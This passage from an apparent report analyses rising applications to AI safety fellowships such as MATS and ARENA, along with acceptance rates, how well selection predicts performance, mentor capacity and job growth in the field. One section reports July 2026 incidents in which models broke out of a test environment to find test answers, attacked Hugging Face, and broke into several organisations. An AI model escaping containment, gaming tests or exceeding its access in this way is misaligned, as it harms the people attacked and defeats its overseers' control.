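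Growth is even faster when measured from summer 2022. The commenter who gave MATS's acceptance rates for summer 2025 put the summer 2022 rate at 33%, which implies about 94 applications for 31 fellows. Growth from there to the 1,454 applications of summer 2025 averages about 2.5-fold a year. Most of that percentage growth came before summer 2024, so MATS's applications grew fastest before any reasoning model was on the market. This is normal for a program starting from almost nothing, but it is evidence against the idea that reasoning models started the rise.

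Kidd may also have counted first-stage applications. The commenter's rates imply about 2,280 of these for summer 2025. If they had grown 1.8-fold in a year, there would have been about 1,270 in summer 2024, and 93% of those applicants would have finished every step, compared with 64% a year later. This explanation is therefore unlikely if Kidd compared summer rounds, but Kidd could have compared winter rounds, for which no first-stage counts exist.

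His figure for prospective mentors, growth of 2.2-fold a year, is easier to check. MATS heard from 87 prospective mentors for winter 2024–25 and about 185 for winter 2026, a 2.1-fold rise. Established researchers became more interested in mentoring at MATS over this period, and the length of the fellows' application form would not have affected their interest.

Kidd gave another growth rate in a January 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, saying that MATS had grown twofold a year throughout its history. He probably meant the size of MATS rather than its applications, because he was comparing it with other fast-growing organisations, Anthropic's alignment science team and the research nonprofit FAR.AI.

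### Dated counts from other programs

ARENA's application numbers look more like a jump. It received about 280 to 370 applications in each of four windows from July 2024 to October 2025, while OpenAI released o1-preview and o3 and both companies released coding agents. In February and March 2026 it received 571, 54% more than in the previous window, even though applications were open for less time.

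ARENA's applications grew by about 35% a year from the first of these windows to the last, almost the same rate as MATS's. But steady growth at that rate would have brought ARENA about 460 applications in June 2025 and 510 in October 2025. It received 280 and 370, which is 39% and 27% fewer. MATS's applications stayed within about 10% of what steady growth would have produced.

MATS and ARENA both had their largest applicant pools in the first four months after the release of Claude Opus 4.5. This is the best evidence for a jump, and it suggests one that began in late 2025 rather than with the first reasoning models. But the two counts aren't independent, because many people apply to both programs, and someone MATS turned down in early 2026 could still have applied to ARENA in March. ARENA's rise also appears in only one application round, and the program hasn't published a count for the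 next.

Other programs have only yearly figures, which can't show whether applications jumped in one month or rose throughout the year. GovAI's applications rose 86% from 2024 to 2025, but only 24% per cohort, and applications to the Cooperative AI Foundation's PhD fellowship rose 35%. These rates are within the range of MATS's. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published application counts by round for its fellowships.

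### Other explanations for the rise

A shorter form could account for most of the apparent jump in applications to MATS. For summer 2026, MATS cut its general application so that most people finished it in one to two hours. Applicants who completed the whole process did not save time. *My experience applying to MATS 6.0* reports 31 hours spent on the 2024 process, with nine interviews in one week. *My MATS 11.0 application experience* reports 35 to 40 hours spent on the autumn 2026 process, but only about two of them on the first form.

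A higher completion rate could explain MATS's summer 2026 count without a jump in interest. In summer 2025, about 64% of those who entered the first stage completed their applications. If the number entering had grown by another 23%, to 2,800, and 79% of them had completed the easier form, MATS would have received about 2,210 applications. This doesn't explain ARENA's rise, since ARENA has its own form.

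The increase in places probably mattered less. Kidd wrote that MATS planned to expand its summer and winter 2026 programs to 120 fellows each. For summer, that is 22% more places than a year earlier, while applications rose 52%. New subjects can't explain the difference, because summer 2025 and summer 2026 both had five tracks, according to MATS. It added its biosecurity and founders' tracks only in the autumn. But summer 2026 had many more mentors, and some people apply because of a particular mentor.

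Funding affects applications less directly, by helping courses grow and send more people on to the fellowships. Kidd described MATS as well funded by Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which has also supported BlueDot and ARENA. On the podcast, he advised applicants to take a BlueDot course and listed seven other programs that would strengthen an application. If BlueDot's applications really were growing 4.7-fold a year in 2025, some of those people would have been ready to try ARENA or MATS by early 2026. The rise would then be a delayed effect of larger courses, and it would be partly a coincidence that it came so soon after Claude Opus 4.5. The company programs may also have increased applications, because the Anthropic program's 200 or more fellows make safety research look like a career that outsiders can enter.

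MATS also advertised the summer 2026 round widely. It sponsored The Cognitive Revolution, whose host told listeners about the deadline and encouraged them to apply. In December 2025, a staff member posted a notice to a mailing list for discrete mathematicians (Eric, 2025, *Fully-Funded Research Fellowship MATS Summer 2026*), and MATS sent reminders to a list for language researchers. Many people in these audiences could do the work but might never see an AI safety forum.

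Earlier experience suggests such publicity has a limited effect. For summer 2023, MATS posted on Twitter and was mentioned on Rob Miles's AI safety channels on YouTube and TikTok. It expected this to lower the average quality of applicants, but had "yet to see a massive influx" from these sources. However, it wrote that while applications were still open, and many people apply in the last few days.

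The effect of forecasts of when AI will match human abilities is harder to separate from the effect of model releases. Some people apply because they have "short timelines", meaning they expect human-level AI within a few years. Around the end of the summer 2026 window, Kidd said MATS worked with a central estimate of 2033 and about a 20% chance by 2028. Forecasters revise their dates when new models come out, so even if forecasts drove applications, the models may have been the original cause. New models may also have increased applications by making research more accessible. Kidd observed that coding agents are lowering the engineering skill needed for AI research, so someone who could not have run an experiment in 2024 might reasonably apply in 2026 without being more worried about AI.

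### Applications written with AI

Language models also make applications easier to write, which could raise the count even if interest stayed the same. MATS checked its summer 2026 applicants' answers with Pangram, software that estimates whether AI wrote a text. *Did AI-detected text in applications hurt outcomes?* reports that 772 of the 2,104 applicants with enough text to check, or 37%, had at least one answer that Pangram rated as very likely AI-written. The share was 22% for the most widely answered question and about half for the technical governance questions. MATS warns that Pangram makes mistakes, especially with people who write in English as a second language and use AI only for editing.

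Without the 772 flagged applicants, the summer 2026 pool would be 1,438. MATS has no count of flagged applicants for earlier rounds, so nobody knows whether their share grew. How much excluding them would change the growth rate depends heavily on their share in summer 2025.

| Share of summer 2025 applicants that Pangram would have flagged | Growth in unflagged applicants, summer 2025 to summer 2026 |
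|---|---|
| None | −1% |
| Half the 2026 share | About +20% |
| The same as in 2026 | +52% |

The top row is unrealistic because ChatGPT had been available for more than two years by spring 2025. The middle row is plausible and would remove the apparent jump. But many flagged applicants would have applied without AI, so excluding all of them overcorrects. The flagged applications were also weaker. On the most common question, streams ranked 5.1% of applicants with flagged answers, compared with 9.7% of those whose answers looked human. If AI increased the number of applicants, the number of strong applicants grew more slowly than the total.

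Outside AI safety, applications for the European Research Council's Starting Grants, which fund early-career researchers in any field, rose 60.4% to 7,710 in the call that closed on October 14, 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU research grant applications surge 60% amid €594m funding limit*. Mari Moora, a vice rector at the University of Tartu who has served on one of the council's panels, sees AI as a major factor. She said in ERR News' *Estonia mulls additional support as competition for EU research grants intensifies* that she had to review many more applications that AI might largely have written, and that average quality had not improved.

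The council also widened eligibility, so the 60% doesn't isolate AI's effect. Researchers previously had to apply between two and seven years after their doctorates, but can now apply at any time in the first ten years. The council's Advanced Grants, for established researchers, are a better comparison, since The Brussels Times does not list them among the schemes with wider eligibility. Applications for these grants rose from 2,534 in 2024 to 3,458 in 2026, or about 17% a year. MATS's 37% a year is roughly twice that. General pressures on research funding and easier writing might therefore explain some of MATS's growth, but probably not all of it. The comparison is loose, because senior professors and recent graduates apply for different reasons.

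Repeat applicants account for less of the increase. In summer 2026, MATS counted 1,633 first-time applicants and 567 who had applied before. The first-time applicants alone outnumbered all 1,454 applicants in summer 2025 by 12%, so if the two counts are comparable, the number of first-time applicants rose by at least that much.

### What a funder and applicants report

In August 2025, a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy wrote that over about a year he had heard of at least four AI safety organisations whose fellowships were receiving sharply more applications. He said growth on this scale wasn't the norm. He was writing to persuade donors and founders to support such programs, and organisations are more likely to tell a funder about a surge than about a flat year.

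His account covers roughly mid-2024 to mid-2025, which includes o1-preview, o3 and the first coding agents. It shows that some programs were growing quickly before Claude Opus 4.5, which makes a single field-wide jump in late 2025 less likely. He did not attribute the growth to any release.

*Stop Applying And Get To Work*, written by someone who began moving into AI safety full-time in March 2025 and had spent many months applying, says the number of applicants was rising "at a preposterous rate". The post gives no figures, and applicants see their own rejections rather than application totals. A person can also get more rejections because they are applying to more competitive programs. The post's advice complicates the idea that short timelines increase applications, because it argues that anyone who expects transformative AI soon and has enough savings should stop applying and start helping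 existing projects.

*My MATS 11.0 application experience* describes a more ordinary motive. A student interested in AI safety wanted a faster way into the field than a master's degree. The account does not name a model release as the reason. The student had already applied to Astra and OpenAI's fellowship, so one person's decision added to the application counts of three programs within a few months.

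Garg had spent years applying for short-term research assistant jobs before turning to AI safety programs in 2026. Some other new applicants may also be job seekers widening their search. These people are not a random sample, and those who write about applying are probably more committed than most applicants.

### Windows after the July 2026 incidents

The July 2026 incidents could have affected applications differently from a new model release, because they showed AI agents causing real harm. On July 16, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, announced that it had detected an autonomous attack on its systems. Days later, OpenAI revealed that its own models had carried out the attack. The models had broken out of a closed test environment to look for the answers to a test, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*. Anthropic then found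 that its Claude models had broken into three organisations, starting as early as April.

Applications for ARENA's round 9.0 had closed four days before the announcement. The next MATS application window closed on September 6, more than seven weeks after the announcement, so people had time to react, but MATS gives no application count for that round.

That window also closed before the next wave of attention. On September 9, an Anthropic researcher announced that he had resigned because he feared AI could cause human extinction. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that public attention to AI risk then surged. ERA's application window closed only four days after his announcement, and AI Safety Camp's ran in late November, but neither program has published counts that would show an effect.

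### Data that would separate the two accounts

MATS could settle much of the question by publishing the number of first-stage and completed applications for every round since 2022, along with the steps each round required. A jump in interest should raise the first-stage count whether or not the form became easier to finish. Counting first-time applicants separately would show how much of any increase came from new people rather than repeat applicants. Running Pangram on the older applications would show how much AI-written text had grown, and would take little work because MATS already has the text.

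Expression-of-interest forms are more useful than the dates of applications within a window, because applications pile up before the deadline whatever the news. Larkin notes that nearly every program keeps a form open between rounds, and MATS invited podcast listeners to leave their names before the summer 2026 window opened. Weekly sign-ups would show whether interest rose within days of a release or incident, or was already rising. BlueDot's monthly courses could provide a similar record.

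Programs can also measure the response to their advertising. The link in MATS's notice to mathematicians carries a tag that identifies the mailing list, so MATS may already know how many applicants came from it. Programs could also ask applicants, in the same way every year, when they first considered safety work and what prompted it.

The winter 2027 count would be the first new test. MATS would have received about 1,780 applications if they kept growing at 37% a year from the 1,296 of winter 2026, or about 1,910 if they repeated the previous winter's 48% growth. A number well above these would suggest a jump. But the stipend has risen, the form takes longer to complete, and the new autumn round may have attracted some people who would otherwise have applied for winter. MATS would therefore also need to publish the number of first-time applicants.

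## What acceptance rates show about unmet interest

MATS accepted 33% of its applicants in summer 2022, its first round with open applications. In summer 2025, it accepted 4.3% of the people who entered the first stage, or about 7% of those who completed every step. For summer 2026, MATS reports making offers to 5.7% of its 2,203 applicants. Rates this low could mean that many capable people want to work on AI safety but can't find a way in. They could also mean that each person applies to many programs, or that most applicants aren't ready.

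The 2022 and 2025 rates come from a late-2025 forum comment. The commenter is evidently Kidd, since others in the discussion call him Ryan and hold him responsible for MATS's choices. The table covers the rounds in between, using application counts from MATS.

| Round | Completed applications | Fellows | Fellows as a share of applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | About 94 (implied) | 31 | 33% |
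| Winter 2023–24 | 429 (may include incomplete ones) | 63 | 14.7% |
| Summer 2024 | 1,184 | 88–96 (estimated) | 7–8% |
| Winter 2024–25 | 878 | 77 | 8.8% |
| Summer 2025 | 1,454 | 98 | 6.7% |
| Winter 2026 | 1,296 | 87 | 6.7% |
| Summer 2026 | 2,210 | 120 (planned) | 5.4% |

The estimate for summer 2024 is based on the 95 mentor evaluations listed in MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?*. The next three cohorts had between 0.99 and 1.08 evaluations per fellow.

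Most of the fall in MATS's acceptance rate happened before summer 2024. In an older comment, Kidd put the rate at about 15%, which matches the figure for winter 2023–24. Since summer 2024 it has dropped by only two or three percentage points, and the shorter first application form may explain part of that.

The recent fall in MATS's acceptance rate is steeper when counting offers instead of fellows. *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?*, by MATS, lists 117 people who passed the bar for winter 2026 and notes that this round's figure uses actual offers. That would be 9% of completed applications, although only 87 fellows took part. On this count, the rate fell from 9% to 5.7% in one round, while the share who became fellows fell from 6.7% to 5.4%.

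### Whether places kept up with interest

In late 2025, a Pivotal staff member guessed that acceptance rates across AI safety programs had stayed about the same for two years, because places had grown along with interest. They gave the example of Pivotal, whose places grew about 2.5-fold from 2024 to 2025. But Pivotal's acceptance rate would have stayed constant only if applications had also grown about 2.5-fold, and it hasn't published its application counts.

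Three other programs have enough figures for a test.

| Program | 2024 | 2025 | Early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS (fellows, summer rounds) | 7–8% | 6.7% | 5.4% |
| ARENA (people selected) | 9% | 9–11% | 6% |
| GovAI (fellows) | 0.37% | 0.45% | — |

The guess is reasonably accurate from mid-2024 to the end of 2025. It is wrong if the two years start with MATS's winter 2023–24 round, when the rate was about twice as high, though the application count for that round is doubtful. It also stopped being true at MATS and ARENA soon after the staff member made it. The one report of a steep fall elsewhere, at FIG, gives no dates or counts, so it can't be checked.

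If applications and places both double, the acceptance rate stays the same but the number of rejections also doubles. GovAI's acceptance rate rose slightly between 2024 and 2025, but the number of applications it rejected grew from about 9,700 to 17,900. At MATS, rejections rose from roughly 1,100 in summer 2024 to 1,360 a year later.

### Applications and people

Some of those failed applications came from people who got in somewhere else. Suppose 10,000 people each file five applications, and all the programs together have 2,000 places. The programs receive 50,000 applications and accept 4% of them, but 20% of the people get a place. The programs send 48,000 rejections, but only 8,000 people are left without a place. If everyone filed ten applications instead of five, the acceptance rate would fall to 2%, but the number of people without a place would still be 8,000.

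SPAR's figures show the same effect within one program. According to SPAR's *Advice for applying*, 20% of people who applied to three to five projects in fall 2025 got a place, as did 33% of those who applied to six to ten. If every application had an equal and independent chance, that chance would be about 5%, whether someone sent four applications or eight. At that rate, mentors turned down about 19 in 20 of these applications, while a fifth to a third of the applicants got in. Only 13% of people who applied to one or two projects got a place, but they may have been less committed, so the figures don't prove that sending more applications would have helped them.

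Demand also varied widely between SPAR projects that round, from five applications for the least popular to 249 for the most popular. If each of these two projects had three places, their acceptance rates would be 60% and 1.2%.

yeedrag (2025), in *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, describes spending about 60 hours on seven applications, three of which brought offers. MATS and MARS each counted a rejection, but yeedrag took part in SPAR and accepted a place at Astra, then declined a final interview at LASR Labs. The ERA offer went unused, which may have freed a place for someone else.

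Some rejected applicants may succeed when they reapply. MATS reports that in summer 2026, its streams ranked 15.2% of applicants who had applied before, compared with 6.2% of first-time applicants. Returning applicants made up about a quarter of the pool but 46% of the people ranked. MATS suggests that they may have learned to write stronger applications, or that people who haven't improved tend not to reapply.

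Nobody knows how many different people apply to these programs each year. A shared database of applicants could provide the number. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* says that one is in development, but that data protection law may not allow it.

### Pivotal's calculator

Pivotal worried that capable people were giving up when they saw rates below 5%. For its early 2026 round it estimated its own rate at 3.5% and offered a calculator for deciding whether to apply. Its published examples fit this formula:

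- Expected value = chance of acceptance × (fellowship pay + other benefits − income given up) + £10 − cost of applying

In one example, an undergraduate has a 2% chance of getting a fellowship that pays £7,500. The student values its other benefits at £8,000 and would otherwise earn £3,000 from part-time work, so getting the fellowship would be a gain of £12,500. A 2% chance of that is worth £250. Adding a small allowance of £10 for what the student learns by applying, and subtracting £80 for four hours of work on the application, leaves £180, so the student should apply.

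The second example is closer to breaking even. An early-career professional has a 10% chance of getting a place, would give up £16,000 if accepted, values the other benefits at £10,000 and would spend £180 worth of time applying. Applying produces an expected loss of £20 at the ordinary pay, or an expected gain of £180 at the higher pay for senior fellows. If the application took two hours instead of three, the ordinary pay would also produce an expected gain, of £40.

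Whether applying is worthwhile depends heavily on the other benefits, which applicants have to value for themselves. Pivotal suggests that doing good could be worth tens of thousands of "moral pounds" to someone who considers AI safety the most pressing problem. A value that large would make applying worthwhile for almost anyone.

The calculator could therefore lower acceptance rates considerably. The undergraduate breaks even at a 0.56% chance of acceptance. If all applicants were in that position and had equal chances, applying to a program with 25 places would be worthwhile until about 4,500 people had applied. At four hours each, they would spend over 700 hours on applications for every place, about twice the working hours in a nine-week fellowship. Pivotal acknowledges that each new applicant slightly lowers the others' chances, but the calculator leaves out that effect. By the summer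 2026 round, Pivotal Research had also shortened its application form. If an application takes two hours, the undergraduate's break-even point falls to 0.24%.

One applicant, unconvinced by the argument, replied that people trying to enter the field often submit as many applications as they have energy for, so applying to Pivotal means one fewer application elsewhere. The same person suspected that a few strong candidates have a good chance and most have almost none, which would make the average acceptance rate a poor guide for anyone. Pivotal answered that applicants can adjust for most of this by valuing their time more highly. That works only if they know which group they are in, and Pivotal concedes that people are bad at judging their own chances.

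Pivotal's acceptance rate went from an estimated 3.5% to "typically around 3%". The change is too small, and both figures are too rough, to show whether the calculator had any effect. If it did, the extra applications came from people who were already interested but had thought applying was pointless.

### How many rejected applicants could have done the work

The summer 2026 waiting list gives the best minimum estimate of unmet interest in MATS. Streams had ranked the 63 people on it, so mentors had looked at their applications and were willing to consider them, but there weren't enough places. With room for all of them, MATS would have made offers to 8.6% of applicants instead of 5.7%.

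Rejection by one stream is weak evidence about whether another would want the applicant. MATS's *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* describes a five-hour research engineering test that 87 people completed in summer 2026 for a stream run jointly by Anthropic and OpenAI. The stream made six offers and turned down 80 people after the test. Other streams ranked about 23 of those 80 (29%). The six who got offers scored much higher on average, 31.8 against 22.2, so the stream had a reason to choose them.

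When MATS was accepting about 15% of applicants, Kidd wrote that many of those rejected were "very proficient researchers or engineers", some with experience in AI safety research. SPAR tells rejected applicants that it can't take everyone who would be an excellent fit and that the gap between those it accepts and rejects can be small. Neither says how many strong applicants were rejected, and both have reasons to speak well of them. Kidd's claim appeals to donors because it implies that more funding would produce more good researchers, and SPAR needs to be kind to the people it rejects.

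*How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* sorts rejected applicants into four types: near misses who would have been a good fit if there had been room, people who need more training, people who applied for the wrong kind of program, and people who would probably struggle even after more training. Its author gathered rejection letters from about 20 organisations and found that many send everyone the same one. ML4Good, however, has seven versions, and SPAR has a separate letter for people in its top 10%. These two programs must already sort their rejected applicants, so they could publish how many fall into each group.

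Standards for who can do the work also vary. The host of The Cognitive Revolution summed up his interview with Kidd by saying that some tangible research output is practically required to get into MATS. Yet *My MATS 11.0 application experience* is a student's account of getting into an OpenAI stream a few months later with no machine learning experience on their résumé. If mentors sometimes accept such applicants and they do well, many more of the rejected applicants might also have been able to do the work.

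### How well selection predicts performance

MATS's records from winter 2024–25 to winter 2026 raise doubts about whether it can reliably tell which applicants will do well, and so about whether most of the people it rejected were weaker candidates. In those three rounds, many applicants took the same CodeSignal coding test. MATS compared the scores with who got in and with the ratings that mentors later gave the fellows.

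| Round | Chance that a successful applicant outscored an unsuccessful one | Correlation between test score and mentor rating | Fellows compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2024–25 | 71% | −0.11 | 57 |
| Summer 2025 | 70% | −0.18 | 70 |
| Winter 2026 | 78% | +0.02 | 71 |

The second column would be 50% if the test had nothing to do with admission. A correlation of 1 would mean that better scores always went with better ratings, and a correlation of 0 would mean there was no relationship. So the test helped predict who got in, but not which of them did well. MATS took this as strong evidence against using the test to score applicants. A high score didn't guarantee a place. One applicant, yeedrag, was rejected with the maximum score of 600 and knew of people who got in with 500 or even 480.

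MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* also analyzes several application features together, including education, technical background and, for the two later rounds, reviewers' scores for things like publications and motivation. These explain 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' ratings in the three rounds. The accompanying summary puts the figure below 25% in every round, but the last two are higher. Another part of the analysis lists smaller samples for the first two rounds.

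The percentages are probably too high, because a formula with many features will fit some of the variation in a small group by luck. MATS seems to have used about five features for the first round and nine for the others. Random numbers in place of those features would still have explained about 9%, 14% and 17% of the variation on average, so the first round's 8% is no better than chance.

But a test that is good at screening out weak applicants can look useless when checked against mentors' ratings, because mentors rate only the people who got in, and those people resemble each other more than the whole pool does. Suppose test scores had a 0.5 correlation with performance among all applicants, but varied only a third as much among the fellows. The correlation among the fellows would be about 0.19, and with 57 to 71 people MATS couldn't reliably tell that from zero.

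Selection can even make higher scores on a useful test go with worse ratings among the people selected. Mentors who take someone with a weak coding score usually have another reason, such as an impressive paper or deep knowledge of the field, so fellows with low scores tend to have other strengths. This may be why fellows with higher scores tended to get lower marks for commitment to MATS's mission in all three rounds, with correlations of −0.29, −0.33 and −0.14.

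MATS's combined score for summer 2026 distinguished applicants whom streams ranked from those they didn't better across the full applicant pool than among people who had already passed some screening. MATS reports that, across all applicants to the empirical track, an applicant ranked by at least one stream had a higher score than an applicant ranked by none 82% of the time. Among applicants who had already passed the first two stages, the figure was 68%. The score had almost no correlation (0.05) with results on the joint stream's test, but MATS notes that everyone who took that test had already passed several rounds of selection.

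It is also unclear how well the ratings measure performance. Mentors give separate marks for knowledge of the subject, carrying out research, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission. According to MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?*, a single overall impression accounts for 60–80% of the variation, so a mentor who likes a fellow's research tends to give high marks for everything. MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* examines another score that MATS gives during the program. That score correlated only weakly with mentors' ratings, falling from 0.23 to 0.06 over the three rounds, and had almost no correlation with whether fellows went on to publish.

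MATS concludes that it can hope to identify people who are unlikely to succeed, but that ranking those in the top fifth is largely guesswork. If that refers to the summer 2026 pool, the top fifth is about 440 people, of whom at most 126 got offers. The other 300 or more would include many people about as promising as those who got in. This estimate is much looser than the 63 on the waiting list. It also assumes that MATS can't tell these people apart because they are similar, but the reason could be that its measures are poor.

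Programs would need to admit some applicants from below the usual cutoff to find out how well they do. Kidd has set out the case for choosing some MATS fellows at random, and imagined learning within 6 to 18 months how much difference the program makes. He thought the main risk was to the world rather than to the participants, presumably because the field could lose good researchers. MATS could limit that risk with a small trial, making most of its offers as usual and choosing the last 30 at random from applicants just above and just below the cutoff.

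### Mentors as the limit on places

Programs can't admit more good applicants unless someone can supervise them. Kidd has argued that training a researcher often requires an apprenticeship, because mentors pass on knowledge that is hard to write down. He has also argued that few people can mentor in this way. MATS employs research managers to support fellows, but they free up little of the mentors' time. In its winter 2023–24 retrospective, MATS reported that the median mentor got 10% more done because of the research managers.

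Plenty of people want to be mentors, though. MATS accepted every mentor who applied in summer 2022, but only 44% in winter 2024–25, half in summer 2025 and 27% in winter 2026. If MATS had accepted all of the roughly 185 mentors who applied for winter 2026, with the same number of fellows per mentor, it would have had about 320 places, enough for a quarter of that round's fellowship applicants.

So the number of mentors whom MATS's advisers rate highly limits its intake, as do money, staff and space. MATS may well be right to be selective about mentors, since a poor one can waste a fellow's time and a good deal of money. But it hasn't published a comparison of how fellows did under higher- and lower-rated mentors, so it's hard to say how many places it gives up for a given gain in quality.

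SPAR shows how quickly a program can find mentors when the commitment is smaller. According to SPAR, it offered 46 projects in spring 2025, more than 80 that fall, and over 130 the following spring, about 50% more than in the fall. It expected to accept over 200 people in fall 2025 and took about 300. Kidd said he would bet that the average SPAR participant has much less research impact than the average MATS fellow, but he also said the two groups differ in many other ways and suggested following both over several years.

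Tying places to particular mentors can leave good applicants out even when there is room. Pivotal used to choose its fellows first and then find them mentors. In 2025 it switched to what Pivotal Research's *Applications Open* calls a "mentor-first" approach, in which people apply to one or more named mentors. This makes a good match more likely, but if ten strong candidates choose a mentor with one place, nine of them may miss out while another mentor takes a weaker applicant. LASR Labs instead admits people before giving them a project, and yeedrag disliked not knowing what the project would be.

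### Whether larger cohorts lowered quality

If MATS had run out of good applicants, its fellows should have got worse as the cohorts grew. In the late 2025 discussion, a critic who recruits for Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind the LessWrong forum, said the typical participant had become weaker over several cohorts. According to the critic, half of them couldn't explain at the end of the program why AI might be an existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival. The critic thought they might be better machine learning researchers than the early fellows but contributed less to the field.

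The critic blamed the growing number of applicants. As places become more valuable, more people learn to present themselves as what the program wants, which makes selection less reliable. A program that relies on tests and publications will then fill up with people who are good at those. On this view, a falling acceptance rate is a warning sign. The critic also expected rejected applicants to press for lower standards, as has happened at elite universities. Kidd said he hadn't felt much such pressure.

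Kidd replied that mentors' ratings, coding scores and the jobs fellows went on to get had consistently improved. He rejected the claim about half the fellows. He agreed that fellows now spend more time on experiments and less on strategic arguments about AI than earlier fellows did, and he thought this was good. He attributed this change to a move toward mentors who do experimental work. MATS had tried workshops and reading groups on strategy, but few people took part.

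The critic answered that ratings might be rising just because more mentors now wanted machine learning skill and little else. Kidd agreed that this was basically correct. They agreed about much of what had changed, but disagreed about whether a program like MATS should select for skill at experiments or for an understanding of the risks.

Others in the discussion gave more qualified views. A former participant who attended both the fourth and eighth rounds thought quality had slipped slightly, with fewer outstanding people in the later round but also fewer very weak ones. Some fellows seemed never to have thought much about existential risk, but most were very concerned. A MATS mentor found most projects at a recent poster session shallow and blamed incentives, because a finished paper helps a fellow's career more than three months of thinking. Another commenter pointed out that the first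 cohorts could draw on people who had been interested in AI safety for years, but that larger cohorts would soon run out of such people.

Kidd also cited the falling acceptance rate, though he didn't claim it proved quality had risen. It couldn't, because many more applications would lower the rate whether they were weak or strong. Mentors' ratings are more useful evidence.

| Round | Evaluations | Average rating (out of 10) | Share rated 8 or higher |
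|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | 95 | 7.20 | 22% |
| Winter 2024–25 | 76 | 7.34 | 33% |
| Summer 2025 | 106 | 7.16 | 25% |
| Winter 2026 | 93 | 7.52 | 40% |

The ratings don't support Kidd's claim of consistent improvement over these rounds. When he made it, the winter 2026 fellows hadn't yet been through the program, and the average for summer 2025 was slightly below that for summer 2024. He may have had earlier cohorts in mind. The winter 2026 rating was higher, but MATS calculated that round's overall rating differently, which could explain some of the rise. MATS describes the ratings as stable, with no clear jump in quality.

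The ratings don't show a steady decline either. If the typical fellow had become much worse at the work mentors wanted done, the ratings should have fallen, unless mentors' standards fell too. That could have happened, because the mentors changed from round to round. The critic asked for ratings broken down by mentor, which would help by making it possible to compare the ratings that the same mentor gave in different rounds.

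The ratings can't settle the argument about existential risk, because mentors' marks for knowledge of AI safety follow their overall impressions too closely to be much of a test. The former participant suggested asking applicants a few basic questions without internet access, such as why a system trained by reinforcement learning might start to seek power. If MATS asked fellows the same questions at the end of every round, it could find out whether half of them really can't answer.

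MATS grew from 77 fellows in winter 2024–25 to 98 in summer 2025, and the average rating dropped by only 0.18 points. This suggests that MATS could add places at about that pace and still find people whom mentors were happy with. However, the applicant pool was also much larger in summer, so the comparison doesn't show how the next 21 people on the winter list would have done.

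## Evidence on whether the field absorbed the people it trained

AI safety programs probably trained more people in 2026 than the field added jobs. The size of the gap is uncertain because the estimates of both numbers are rough and count different things.

### Graduates and jobs

For *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), Weronika Żurek, who had been in the field for only four months, collected what she could find on AI safety hiring from roughly the past three years. She expected 2,000 to 2,500 people to graduate from research fellowships in 2026, but didn't list the programs behind this range. It seems to come from her own research, which was then unpublished, and no later data from her appears to be available.

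Full-time fellowships alone are unlikely to total 2,000 people. The winter and planned summer rounds of MATS, the Anthropic Fellows Program and GovAI's seasonal fellowships account for about 460 people in 2026. Two rounds of SPAR at its 2025 size would add 600. Żurek's total therefore probably includes part-time projects, whose participants can keep their jobs and may not want new ones.

Anyone who finishes two programs in a year is also counted twice. For example, one fellow in IAPS's *2026 AI Policy Fellows* (2026) had recently completed MATS. In Chris Clay's dataset, published in *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, 139 of 647 alumni (21.5%) had done at least one other fellowship. If the same share of the 2026 graduates finished two programs that year, 2,000 to 2,500 completions would mean about 1,650 to 2,050 people. Many people do their two programs in different years, so the true correction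 may be smaller. But Clay's data may miss some second fellowships, because he relied on LinkedIn, where people are less likely to list the less competitive programs.

Stephen McAleese made the most detailed count of jobs in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025). He estimated that the field had about 1,100 full-time equivalents, with about 600 in technical research and 500 in policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. He used an AI research tool to find organisations, then visited their websites to estimate how many people worked at each.

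Readers found that McAleese's count was too low in some places and too high in others. It leaves out people who work on safety at universities and companies but don't belong to a safety organisation. He had already suspected, in *What happened to the only 400 people work in AI safety*, that academia was growing faster than the organisations he tracked. The count also includes people who work on other subjects. A researcher at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which he listed with 25 FTEs, thought perhaps a quarter of the centre's work was relevant. The technical section also lists Apart Research twice, once with 10 FTEs and once with 40.

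McAleese's estimate that technical staff grew 21% a year is probably too low. His list has only a founding year and one staff number for each organisation, so his curve seems to count each organisation at its 2025 size from the year it was founded. Google DeepMind, for example, would have had 30 safety researchers in 2010. This inflates the early years and hides any growth within organisations. His totals of 400 in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025 imply growth of about 40% a year, although a more thorough search in 2025 could account for some of that.

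Kidd has since estimated that the field has 2,000 to 4,000 FTEs, in an undated comment that gives no method. Growth can't explain the whole difference, because 1,100 people growing at 40% would reach only about 1,540 after a year. He must be using a broader definition, perhaps one that includes more academics and company staff. The two estimates aren't fully independent, because Kidd had shared data on organisations with McAleese.

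In *AI safety undervalues founders*, from late 2025, Kidd also wrote that "deployed research talent" was growing 25% a year, far more slowly than applications to MATS. He didn't define the term, and he warned that some of the post's claims had less support than he would like. He hoped the field would grow 10- to 100-fold in eight years. At 25% a year, it would grow about sixfold in that time, and growing tenfold would require about 33% a year.

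The table gives the number of jobs the field would add in a year for each estimate of its size.

| Size of the field (FTEs) | New jobs at 25% growth | New jobs at 40% growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1,100 | 275 | 440 |
| 2,000 | 500 | 800 |
| 4,000 | 1,000 | 1,600 |

Even the highest figure, 1,600, is below Żurek's range. With a field of 2,000, there would be one new job for every 2.5 to 5 graduates. People who leave the field also free up jobs, and some graduates return to a degree or an existing job. But graduates from earlier years and people who never did a fellowship compete for the same jobs. The comparison shows that the field could not have hired every graduate into a new job, but it does not show how many graduates looked for one and did not find it.

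### What employers lack

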